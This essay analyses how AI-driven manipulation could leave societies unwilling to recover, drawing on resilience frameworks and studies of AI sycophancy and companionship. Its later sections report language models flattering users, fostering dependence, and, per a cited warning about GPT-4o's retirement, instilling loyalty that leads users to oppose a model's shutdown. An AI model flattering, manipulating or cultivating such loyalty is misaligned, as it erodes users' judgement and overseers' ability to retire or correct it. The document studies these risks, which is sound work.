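# Manipulation that leaves its victims unwilling to recover

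## What resilience and manipulation mean

In writing about AI risk, resilience means a society's capacity to withstand harm, repair the damage and adapt, as opposed to preventing the attack. Manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs, wants or actions by bypassing their judgement, often covertly. Plans for resilience usually assume that a society will notice the damage and try to repair it. Manipulation puts that assumption in doubt because it might leave people seeing nothing to repair, and some of them might resist attempts to repair the damage.

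### Stopping a rogue system or surviving it

A rogue AI system is one that operates outside anyone's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, counts this as a loss-of-control scenario only if there is also no clear path to regaining control. One response to such systems is interdiction, which means stopping a dangerous system or attacker before the harm occurs. For example, a company can decline to train the system, a government can block its release, or an operator can shut it down in time. The other response is resilience, which starts from the expectation that some attacks will get through.

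The case for interdiction rests on harms that no later effort can undo. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who advocate resilience, acknowledge in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that some risks could do permanent damage even if a pathway to harm runs unchecked only briefly.

They argue for resilience because they doubt that anyone can stop every system. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, outsiders can cheaply remove safeguards once they have a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and thieves may take the weights of models that nobody meant to release. Restrictions also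 hinder legitimate users, since a model that refuses to discuss virology with terrorists will also refuse medical students. The cost figures are old, but the trend has not reversed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put freely downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones.

RAND, an American research organisation, argues that resilience gains strategic importance as AI risk becomes more severe and spreads more easily. That seems right for harms a society can recover from. For harms it can't recover from, greater severity is a reason to put more resources into interdiction.

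None of these works offers resilience as a substitute for prevention. The disagreement is over how far resilience can be relied on, which depends on how many of the possible harms would leave a society both able and willing to repair itself.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five stages. Someone develops a capability. It then spreads, so various people can access it. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, or a system that has slipped out of control operates without a user. This causes an initial harm, which leads to an impact that might be measured in lives, money or damage to national security.

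Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient. Sending the messages is the use. The initial harm occurs when an employee is fooled and the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes arms and the criminal sells its secrets to another state, the impact could be deaths later on. They define an initial harm as an event that would *by default* leave someone worse off or violate someone's rights. "By default" allows for the possibility that something later prevents a bad impact. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI and then receives more in compensation than the job ever paid has suffered the initial harm but, at least financially, no bad impact.

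Measures at the first two stages change which systems exist and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying, and most of what people mean by interdiction belongs here. Measures further along the chain they call adaptation, and they sort them by the stage at which each one acts:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company keeps its staff's contact details off the web, or the state makes a credible threat of punishment.
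- **Defence** takes the use as given and tries to keep it from succeeding. The company trains its staff to spot suspect emails and lets very few of them open the sensitive files. AI systems that protect against other AI systems can serve here too, an idea for which the paper cites the programmer Vitalik Buterin.
- **Remedy** takes the initial harm as given and limits what follows from it. The company might have planted false documents among the true ones, so that the buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them.

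Avoidance and defence both take place before the initial harm is complete. If they fail, recovery depends on remedy, and the paper's examples of remedy vary considerably in what the victims must do. After a cyberattack on a power grid, the remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation, and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. (Attackers have already disabled electricity grids in Ukrainian cities without help from AI.) After the manipulation of an election, the remedies are an impartial investigation and, in extreme cases, a fresh vote, as has happened in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

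The initial harm in the election case is that voters hold false views they would not otherwise hold. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that voters might believe a faked recording, have the wrong date for the poll, or weigh the candidates differently than "their authentic selves would". The last example is an odd fit, because a new way of weighing candidates is not obviously a false view. The remedy of a fresh vote also helps a citizen who turned up on the wrong day, but a citizen who now weighs the candidates differently will still do so in the second ballot.

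Because the technology keeps changing, a society has to go on choosing such measures, and Bernardi and colleagues describe the work as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks. This means drawing up threat models, which are maps of the causal path from a system to a harm, from whatever information is to hand: reports of large training runs, tests for dangerous capabilities, data on how people use a system, records of incidents.
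2. Identify possible responses and assess them, with an eye to their cost and to any beneficial activity they would hamper.
3. Implement the chosen responses and measure how well they work. The results feed back into the first step.

On this account, resilience is a society's capacity to run the cycle. The paper acknowledges that problems of awareness, organisation and money can block it. Britain and other countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, institutions may be too slow or too poor, and states may fail to coordinate. The cycle also needs somebody who considers the outcome bad and wants it changed, and the paper assumes that such a person will exist.

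### How the texts of 2026 define societal resilience

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) defines resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it arrives. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less harm. Because the definition includes resistance, it covers a fair amount of prevention, so a government could spend its whole resilience budget without preparing for recovery.

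The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting, uses nearly the same list but adds "identify" at the start. The three pillars of its 2025 edition were risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth. The stated reason is that a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone is not enough.

The Safety Report gives concrete examples of recovery measures for physical and digital damage, such as stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics for use after a biological attack and offline backups for use after a cyberattack. For recovery from synthetic media and manipulation, it lists "correction and notification frameworks", which tell customers, the media and the public that a piece of content was synthetic. These frameworks are a remedy for being misinformed, and it is uncertain whether they work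 even for that. The report finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures against AI work, and it notes that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. In the Singapore text, the resilience goal that mentions manipulation is to help the public avoid it through better knowledge of AI.

The Safety Report does mention values in its glossary, which counts people as autonomous when they can form their own beliefs, values and goals and live by them, with real options and without improper outside pressure. It defines collective autonomy similarly for groups. But the report's table of resilience measures has no row for damage to autonomy, so it gives no example of recovery from such damage.

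The word "resilience" is also loose because it covers different capacities. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready societies are for advanced AI, notes that the definition of societal resilience is controversial and separates three capacities within it. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to a disruption, absorb it and recover. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for future challenges and adjust to them. Transformative capacity is the ability to create "new, better pathways" for the whole system, through fundamental institutional change if necessary. The natural test of coping is whether things work as they did before, but transformation can't be tested until someone says what counts as better. A population whose standards an attacker has altered could sincerely report that it has been transformed for the better.

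### Four features of manipulation

The definition of manipulation is disputed even when only humans are involved. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they rely on four features, combined in different ways. The paper deals mainly with systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs that link a system's decisions, the relevant features of the world, and the quantity that training rewards. The system has an incentive to control a feature if a path runs from its decisions to its reward through that feature. For example, the posts that a social media recommender shows today affect the user's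 state tomorrow, which affects tomorrow's clicks, and the recommender is rewarded for clicks. It therefore has an incentive to change the user's state, though it may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or ability.

**Intent** distinguishes systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system has intent, in this sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Under one test the paper reports, a system has intent if it took an action, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them according to its own model of the world. This test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can simply read off its model of the world.

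**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people being persuaded generally know what the other party is trying to do. People who do not know that something is influencing them cannot consent to it and may fail to resist. Asking people whether a system is influencing them is an obvious but poor way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

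**Harm** is the most contested of the four. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and people disagree about whether that is a beneficial manipulation or an affront to autonomy. Under one definition the paper discusses, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline to compare her with. Her state before the influence is the simplest baseline but a poor one, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues point instead to attempts to estimate how she would have changed without the system.

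Covertness and harm matter most for recovery. Whether a system planned its effect matters for preventing future cases, but it doesn't change the victim's condition.

### Beliefs, preferences, values and loyalties

Carroll and colleagues concede that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly. A rough distinction is still useful, and one can be drawn from everyday cases.

A belief is something a person takes to be true. A commuter thinks the last train leaves at eleven, then learns from the timetable that it leaves at half past ten. A preference is a ranking of options. A man who always ordered coffee now orders tea. A value is a standard by which a person judges outcomes, including their own past and future. Someone who prized thrift comes to admire generous spending and now sees their careful years as stingy. A loyalty is a standing commitment to a person, group or system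 that affects whom one trusts and whose side one takes. A woman marries, and when her brother quarrels with her new in-laws, she believes the in-laws before hearing him out.

All of these changes can come about innocently, but they differ in what the person can still check them against. The commuter can check the timetable, and the tea drinker can ask whether tea suits him by standards that haven't changed. The former saver's standards have themselves changed. The woman still has her old standards, but she may discount the person best placed to tell her that she is being unfair.

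A value-altering harm is either a change in the victim's values or loyalties, or a harm that such a change keeps from being repaired. The second kind is familiar from fraud. A pensioner who loses her savings to a swindler has suffered an ordinary loss, which a bank or court could in principle repay. But if she has come to trust the swindler more than her own children, she will not report it.

Suppose attackers cut off a town's electricity. By evening everyone knows, because the lights are out and the shop freezers are thawing, and people call the utility until it sends a crew. Now suppose a long campaign has persuaded a second town that it is better off without a grid. Its residents vote to take down the lines, and they sell the transformers for scrap. They talk about electric light as a habit they are glad to have broken, and when a repair crew arrives, they send it home.

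## Why recovery depends on someone who wants it

The town that gave up its grid could still borrow money, buy transformers and call back the repair crew. It stays without power because its residents don't want power. In the same way, a whole society could keep everything it needs for a recovery and never begin one. The argument for this has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A society can repair a harm only if there is a standard by which its present condition is worse than the one it would otherwise be in.
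2. Someone has to apply that standard and recognise the loss.
3. Someone who recognises the loss has to want it reversed, enough to act.
4. Someone who wants it reversed has to have the means, such as money, equipment, skill and legal authority.
5. Manipulation can remove the standard, the recognition and the wish while leaving the means intact.
6. So a society can have all the means of recovery and still not recover.

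The argument covers only deliberate repair, though people sometimes drift back to their old views without anyone trying to bring them back. For deliberate repair, premises 1 to 4 are close to truisms. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on premise 5, which is a claim about what manipulation can do in practice.

### The standard, the recognition and the wish

Sociologists of law have studied a similar chain in ordinary grievances. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked why only a small fraction of injuries lead to a dispute. They divided the path into three steps. A person sees that an experience has injured them (naming), holds someone responsible (blaming), and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries stop at an early step, before any court or official hears of them.

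People can name a harm only if they have a standard to judge their condition against. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they stopped accepting damaged lungs as normal for the job, even though their lungs were no worse than before.

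People can fail to recognize a harm even when the standard by which they would judge it is intact. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and don't know it. Such ignorance can be "externally manipulated", for example if those responsible for the radiation control the information about it. A diagnosis would be enough for these people to recognize the harm, because they already regard cancer as bad, but it would not help someone whose standard had changed. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that is disvalued by the person who has it, so by their definition the residents of the town without a grid have no injury to name. They concede that an observer must choose somebody's definition of what is injurious before saying that someone has an injury they don't perceive.

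People can also recognise a harm and not want to get away from it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment with an interface that shows people manipulation while they talk to an AI agent. The paper treats recognising manipulation, resisting it and leaving the conversation as separate outcomes, since some users may choose to continue with an agent they know is manipulative. The warnings might even encourage them to stay by making further exposure seem safe. The experiment could not measure how often people leave after recognising manipulation, because its conversations lasted only seven turns and its design could not capture departures.

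For some time, research on adaptation to climate change overlooked the wish to adapt. The Adaptive Capacity Wheel, a scheme for assessing institutions, has 22 criteria under six headings: variety, learning capacity, room for autonomous change, leadership, resources and fair governance. None of these covers whether anybody wants to adapt. *Assessing institutional capacities to adapt to climate change* (Grothmann, Grecksch and colleagues, 2013) added two headings, adaptation motivation and adaptation belief. Motivation depends mainly on how likely people think an impact is and how badly it would affect things they value. Belief is people's conviction that they can adapt successfully. Grothmann and colleagues think it highly improbable that anyone would act unless they had both.

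They tried the extended wheel on water management, flood protection, civil protection and regional planning in north-western Germany, using documents and three to ten interviews in each sector. They found that the additions clearly improved the assessment. This is a reason to measure motivation separately from resources, though it isn't evidence about institutions whose motivation an attacker has removed.

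In the argument above, wanting a reversal enough to act includes adaptation belief, the belief that something might be done about the damage. An attacker could persuade people that the damage is permanent, which is easier than changing what they value. They would still regret the damage but would not try to repair it. Felstiner and colleagues also treat this belief as a condition of having a grievance.

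Manipulation that changes the victim's own standards is the harder case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, uses the term "value judgment distortion" for cases where an AI system changes a user's idea of what is good or right in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values, for instance by offering confident moral verdicts that the user adopts uncritically. Manipulation that changes a victim's loyalties can instead keep her from recognizing a loss. Someone who has come to distrust her doctor, her newspaper and her brother will dismiss the people most likely to tell her about it. Neither kind of influence affects material resources such as money or spare parts.

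### Where the three-step cycle takes a wish for granted

Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle in which a society identifies risks, chooses responses, and then implements and measures them. This cycle depends on all four conditions.

Identifying risks requires a standard, because a threat model traces a path to a negative impact and someone has to decide which impacts are negative. Bernardi and colleagues want threat models to consider the interests and views of everyone with a stake. After a successful campaign of manipulation, those views would include the ones the campaign had instilled. Incident reports also depend on someone recognizing a harm and reporting it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, and so harder to trace than the effects of smoking. Altered values would be even harder to trace, since the people affected would see nothing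 to report.

When a society chooses among responses to a harm, it weighs the resources each one requires and its effect on beneficial activity. This weighing makes sense only for people who want the harm reduced. Anyone who regards the outcome as an improvement will think each response uses resources for no benefit.

The obstacles that Bernardi and colleagues list for the last step include a lack of awareness, which keeps a society from recognizing the problem, and weak institutions and poor coordination, which limit its means to act. Unwillingness is not on the list, though they don't present it as complete. After a society implements a measure, it is supposed to monitor the measure and decide whether to expand, change or drop it. A population whose standards have been altered could follow this procedure correctly and still drop a measure that was working well by its earlier standards.

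In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin explicitly lists, as one precondition for defence, that an AI system must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

### Multiplying the chances

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the wish to recover matters. Suppose that after an ordinary harm, such as a power cut, people in a position to act have a 0.9 chance of recognising the loss. If they recognise it, they have a 0.95 chance of wanting it reversed. If they also want it reversed, they have a 0.8 chance of having the means to do it. The chance of recovery is the product of all three, because each chance is conditional on the ones before it.

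| Illustration | Recognition | Motive | Means | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Harm that removes the motive | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.036 |
| The same harm, with perfect means | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.045 |

The standard has no column of its own because its effect shows up in recognition and motive.

A product of chances can't be larger than the smallest of them, so with motive at 0.05, no improvement in recognition or means can raise the chance of recovery above 0.05. Perfect means would add about 17 percentage points in the ordinary case, taking the chance from 0.68 to 0.86, but less than one point when motive is 0.05. A government that spends its resilience budget on backups, stockpiles and rehearsed repair plans therefore gets nineteen times as much improvement in the chance of recovery for the same money in the ordinary case.

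The figure of 0.9 for recognition is probably too high in the manipulated case, because people who don't mind a loss have less reason to notice it.

Felstiner and colleagues suspected something similar about legal reform. Waiving court costs, setting up small claims courts and providing lawyers all make it easier to bring a claim, which helps people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it. If the poor are less likely to get that far, these reforms may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce.

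### Two measures that can miss the damage

A planner might hope to avoid the question of what people want by measuring the damage directly. Earthquake engineers have a standard way of doing this, which Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003. Let Q(t) be how well a community is functioning at time t, as a percentage of full functioning. If a disaster strikes at t₀ and the community has recovered by t₁, the loss of resilience is

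R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph, this is the area between the line for full functioning and the line for actual functioning. A deep fall that lasts a week can therefore cause as much loss as a shallow one that lasts a year.

Suppose a town's functioning drops from 100 to 60, stays there for ten months, and then returns to 100 all at once. The gap is 40 points, so the loss is 40 × 10 = 400 point-months. Now suppose a campaign has convinced the residents that the reduced condition is as good as a town should be. What used to count as 60 now counts as 100, so by the altered standard both the gap and the loss are zero.

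The residents also have no reason to end the situation after ten months. By the earlier standard, the loss keeps growing by 480 point-months a year, but by the altered standard, the town is functioning perfectly. If the residents now think the old condition was worse, a repair crew that restored it would be causing damage by their standard.

A reasonable reply is that engineers usually measure functioning by something they can count, such as the share of homes with electricity, and a manipulation campaign can't change the count. This holds if the people who decide what to count did so before the manipulation or were never exposed to it. Carroll and colleagues report a related proposal for AI systems, in which the designer specifies in advance which parts of a person's state a system should have no incentive to change and how those parts would naturally develop. But homes with electricity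 are easy to count, and it is much harder to find a count that shows whether voters are weighing candidates as they would have without interference.

Economists often put a price on damage by asking what people would pay to reverse it. This method fails in the same way when the victims don't want to recover. A household that misses its electricity might pay $200 a month to be reconnected, and adding up such sums gives a figure for the harm. But a household glad to be rid of electricity would pay nothing, and it might even pay to stop the reconnection, in which case the harm would be counted as a benefit. A regulator who ranked harms by willingness to pay would therefore rank the most thorough manipulation lowest.

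If people would pay nothing to reverse an influence, that doesn't show that anything is wrong. Someone who has given up cigarettes would pay nothing to have the craving back. If the same households were asked before the influence what they would pay to avoid it, they might name a large sum. The method has no rule for choosing between the two figures.

### Recovery that comes from other people

Someone may still seek recovery even if the victims don't. Premises 2 and 3 require someone who recognises the loss and wants it reversed, but that person need not be a victim. Kritzer, who describes lawsuits as developing across a series of barriers, allows for this at the first, where the injured party "or her agent" must recognise the injury. The pensioner who trusts her swindler may never complain, but her daughter can notice that the savings have gone.

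If the manipulation removes its victims' wish to recover, then recovery has to come from people whose standards and loyalties the influence has not changed. The stronger claim, that no recovery is possible, also requires that the influence affects everyone who could bring about a recovery, and that it lasts.

The philosopher Toby Ord's classification of dystopias includes a case close to the strong claim. He counts an unrecoverable dystopia, a civilisation that has permanently lost most of what gives it value, as one of the main kinds of existential catastrophe. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, summarises his three subtypes. In an undesired dystopia, none of the inhabitants want to live as they do. In an enforced one some do, and in a desired one most do. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar example of an enforced dystopia,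 where people who want to escape lack the means. In a desired dystopia, most people have also lost the wish to escape. The few dissenters may or may not be able to do anything, and if the dystopia covers the whole world, there are no outsiders to help them.

Outsiders can do a good deal to repair damage to shared institutions. A neighbouring region can rebuild a power line that residents took down, a bank can refund a pensioner's stolen savings, and a court can strike down a law that officials passed by fraud. None of these repairs requires anyone's values to change, but they may not last. The residents can take the line down again, and the pensioner can send her refund to the swindler. Outside repair is most secure when the thing repaired works without the cooperation of the people it serves. It is less secure for a court or an election, which needs people to take part in good faith.

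No outsider can repair damage inside a mind by replacing a part. A daughter whose mother has been manipulated by a swindler can show her the bank statements, ask the police to keep the swindler away, and wait, but each of these can work only if her mother reconsiders for herself. Restoring the mother's old loyalties by bypassing her judgement would itself be manipulation. Outsiders may also see damage where there is none, because people sometimes have good reasons for giving up something their neighbours value.

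The weak claim is less alarming than the strong one but still matters for policy, because a society planning for manipulation would have to arrange in advance for someone other than the victims to notice the harm and be able to act on it.

### Partial reach, fading and regret

Three further possibilities would weaken the conclusion, and they do so in different ways.

The influence may reach only part of a population. Suppose each person exposed to a campaign has only a 0.05 chance of still wanting recovery. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one person out of sixty wants it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.95, which is as high as the figure for motive after an ordinary harm. Independence is a big assumption, since one system using one approach on all sixty people might produce the same result in every case. It may also take more than one person who wants recovery to bring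 it about.

How many people must still want recovery depends on what the repair requires. A town might vote on restoring its grid, with support from 5 per cent of the people the campaign reached and 95 per cent of the people it missed. The campaign wins the vote if it has reached more than half of the voters. If it has reached 60 per cent, 41 per cent of voters still want the grid, and they can go to court, run their own generators or press for another vote. An attacker would have to reach far more people to prevent all recovery than to win a single decision. This is a reason to doubt the strong claim wherever power and information are widely spread, and to worry more where a few people control the means of repair.

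The effects may fade, in which case recovery may only be delayed. If the wish to repair the town returned after two years and the work then took ten months, the loss by the earlier standard would be 40 × 34 = 1,360 point-months instead of 400, which is serious but finite. But the means may disappear during the delay, as they do when residents sell the transformers and the engineers find work elsewhere. If means have fallen to 0.3 by the time motive has recovered to 0.6, and recognition is still at 0.9, the chance of recovery is only 0.16. An attacker who can keep renewing the influence can also stop it from fading. Recovery therefore depends on the wish returning before the means are gone and before the attacker can act again.

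Regret differs from fading because a person can regret a change while keeping the values it produced. A resident might still dislike electric light and yet be angry to learn that a hostile group wrote the campaign that put her off it. Felstiner and colleagues describe how someone in a dispute may think the other side made a mistake, then talk to a lawyer and come away believing it acted in bad faith. The dispute is then about something worse, though the event is the same. Evidence about how an influence worked might go further and make a contented victim want something done, and recovery would no longer depend entirely on outsiders.

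This can happen only if some of the person's earlier standards have survived. The resident no longer cares about electricity, but she still objects to being deceived, so the evidence gives her a reason to reconsider. If the campaign had also taught her that deception in a good cause is fine, the same evidence would leave her unmoved.

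## How influence removes the wish to recover, and what AI systems have been seen to do

Plain deception hides a loss without removing the victim's wish to recover from it. Suppose a man pays £3,000 for roof repairs that the builder never carries out. He is content until a neighbour checks the roof and tells him. He then wants his money back without needing to be persuaded.

Flattery from a chatbot can lose its effect in the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses what users write about ChatGPT, describes people who realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. They lost motivation and began to question whether the work was valid. This was unpleasant, but it restored doubts they had reason to have.

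The neighbour's report works because five conditions hold. The man still thinks it is bad to be cheated, he believes his neighbour, he feels no loyalty to the builder, he can complain without losing much, and he regards the payment as something the builder tricked him into, not as a considered choice. Manipulation can undermine any of these conditions, and a person may then learn the truth and still want nothing done.

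### Five routes around the truth

An influencer can change the standard by which the victim judges the result. This depends less on false claims than on repeated judgments and examples. Suppose a new manager praises people who stay late and jokes about those who leave at five. After a year, an accountant who used to keep her evenings free looks down on anyone who still does. When her sister points out how rarely she is home for dinner, she already knows and is proud of it. The change may not last where the new standard conflicts with an older one that the manager didn't influence. The accountant may still think it wrong to break a promise to a child, and missing a birthday she had promised to attend could make her reconsider the rest.

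Discrediting the people who would give a warning takes less work. An adviser who is after a woman's savings might tell her that her brother will soon accuse him, because her brother wants the money for himself. Say she puts the chance that the adviser is a fraud at 0.1. She thinks her brother would object with probability 0.8 if the adviser were a fraud, and 0.1 if he were honest. By Bayes' rule, an objection from her brother should raise her estimate to

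(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47.

Suppose the adviser has convinced her that her brother would object just as readily to an honest man. Both probabilities are then 0.8, so his objection leaves her estimate at 0.1. If she thinks her brother would be even keener to drive off an honest adviser, say with probability 0.9, the warning lowers her estimate slightly, to 0.09. Her reasoning is sound each time, but she starts from a false premise about her brother. Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a critic, such as a bank balance she can look up herself, gets past this defence, and a warning from someone the adviser had praised might too.

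Loyalty can make the truth harder to accept. The influencer offers belonging, perhaps through shared enemies, favours and confidences. For example, a party member who has spent ten years knocking on doors may hear that the leader takes bribes. If the story is true, he has made a fool of himself in front of his neighbours, so he asks who leaked it instead of whether it is true. A split in the party would weaken the leader's hold on him, because he could then turn against the leader without turning against the cause. A stronger loyalty can also weaken it, such as loyalty to a daughter whom the leader's conduct has harmed.

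Sometimes the victim knows the truth and dislikes it, but still doesn't want to go back because going back would be too hard. A man sells his house to join a commune, hands over the proceeds and stops answering his old friends' letters. Eight years later, at fifty-three, with no savings and no recent work, he concludes that the founder is a fraud. He may be right that leaving would make him worse off. In time he may also stop wanting a life he thinks he can't have. Outsiders can do a lot without trying to change his mind, since a spare room or a job would make leaving easier.

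Finally, an influencer can make the change feel self-chosen by asking questions instead of giving orders, offering options that all lead the same way, and moving in steps small enough to agree to. The person remembers making every decision, and she describes the experience just as someone who really did make up her own mind would. There may be no lie to expose, and the suggestion that somebody steered her sounds like an insult. But evidence about other people might make her reconsider. For example, she may believe she reached a conviction through long private reflection, then learn that four thousand strangers reached it in the same month after answering the same nine questions.

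Research on AI systems bears on parts of these routes, and much of it concerns systems that nobody built to manipulate.

### Flattery and the willingness to make amends

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

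The study also measured how willing people were to repair a relationship after a conflict. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and whether they ought to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. Those who talked to the flattering model, which treated their actions as justified, rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The two groups were about equally likely to call their model objective or fair, which suggests that those who were flattered mistook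 the flattery for an independent opinion.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other model told people that they had behaved badly, and that criticism may have made them more willing to apologise. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it had no group that talked to a neutral model or to nobody. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* that reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and reaches the same conclusion about repair.

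At the end of the live experiment, after collecting all the ratings, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance had been set in advance and was not a real judgement. They did not ask about apologising again after this disclosure, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning the truth restores the willingness to make amends.

Friends and relatives can correct bad advice from a chatbot, but only if people still turn to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether flattery weakens this safeguard. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, the flattering AI's users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point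 scale, they preferred people over the AI by 0.37 points less than the neutral AI's users did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70.

But they spent just as much time with other people, so this is at most weak evidence of broken ties. There was no sign that flattery discredits the people who might object. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less.

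Many people choose flattery when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants try all three kinds of AI, unlabelled, for a few minutes each, and just over half (54.6 per cent) chose to continue with the flattering one. This group tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Flattery can also keep people from recognising an error. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule, much as if they had seen only evidence that agreed with their guess.

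Warning users may be only a partial remedy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her but doesn't know how much. After each reply she updates her views of both the question and the chatbot. She grows sceptical when the flattery is extreme, but she can still spiral into false confidence when it is less obvious. The simulated user is an idealised reasoner, and real people might do better or worse.

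### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Someone can become attached to an AI system without coming to admire it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's warmth by degree, using a direction they had found in its internal activity. Adding it made the model's replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

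In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people became more attached over the month. Their sadness when conversations ended increased, and it increased faster with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future.

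Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. That figure includes people who talked to cold versions of the AI as well as warm ones. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one more such person for every 23 people. Talking to a warm version about emotional matters, instead of a cold version about politics, led to one more for every 11.

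Participants could tell that the experience was getting worse, so they had kept their standards, but they felt a growing pull towards it. This fits the route that makes leaving hard better than the one that alters judgement. Participants also showed a hint of loyalty. They still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm versions moved them 14 points towards "friend". A month of warm conversation had no measurable effect on loneliness and social connection.

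Nor does more warmth always produce more attachment. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put people off.

It is unclear how long these effects last. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, which might mean that only repeated contact changes them. But the daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations, while the others answered after a month without any, so fading could explain some of the difference. The researchers also did not assign people to the two trials at random.

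### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and some users grieved. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English, including one from a person who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users protested so strongly that OpenAI temporarily brought the old model back for paying users. Protesters used the slogan #keep4o and described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that outside developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February.

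The same paper relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Such loyalty would hamper interdiction as well as recovery, because some of the people exposed to a dangerous system would campaign against shutting it down.

The protests fit this worry only in part. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 of them, or 27 per cent. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o or objected that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools, which are complaints any customer might make about a discontinued product. The posts came from people who cared enough to protest, so the share is weak evidence about users in general.

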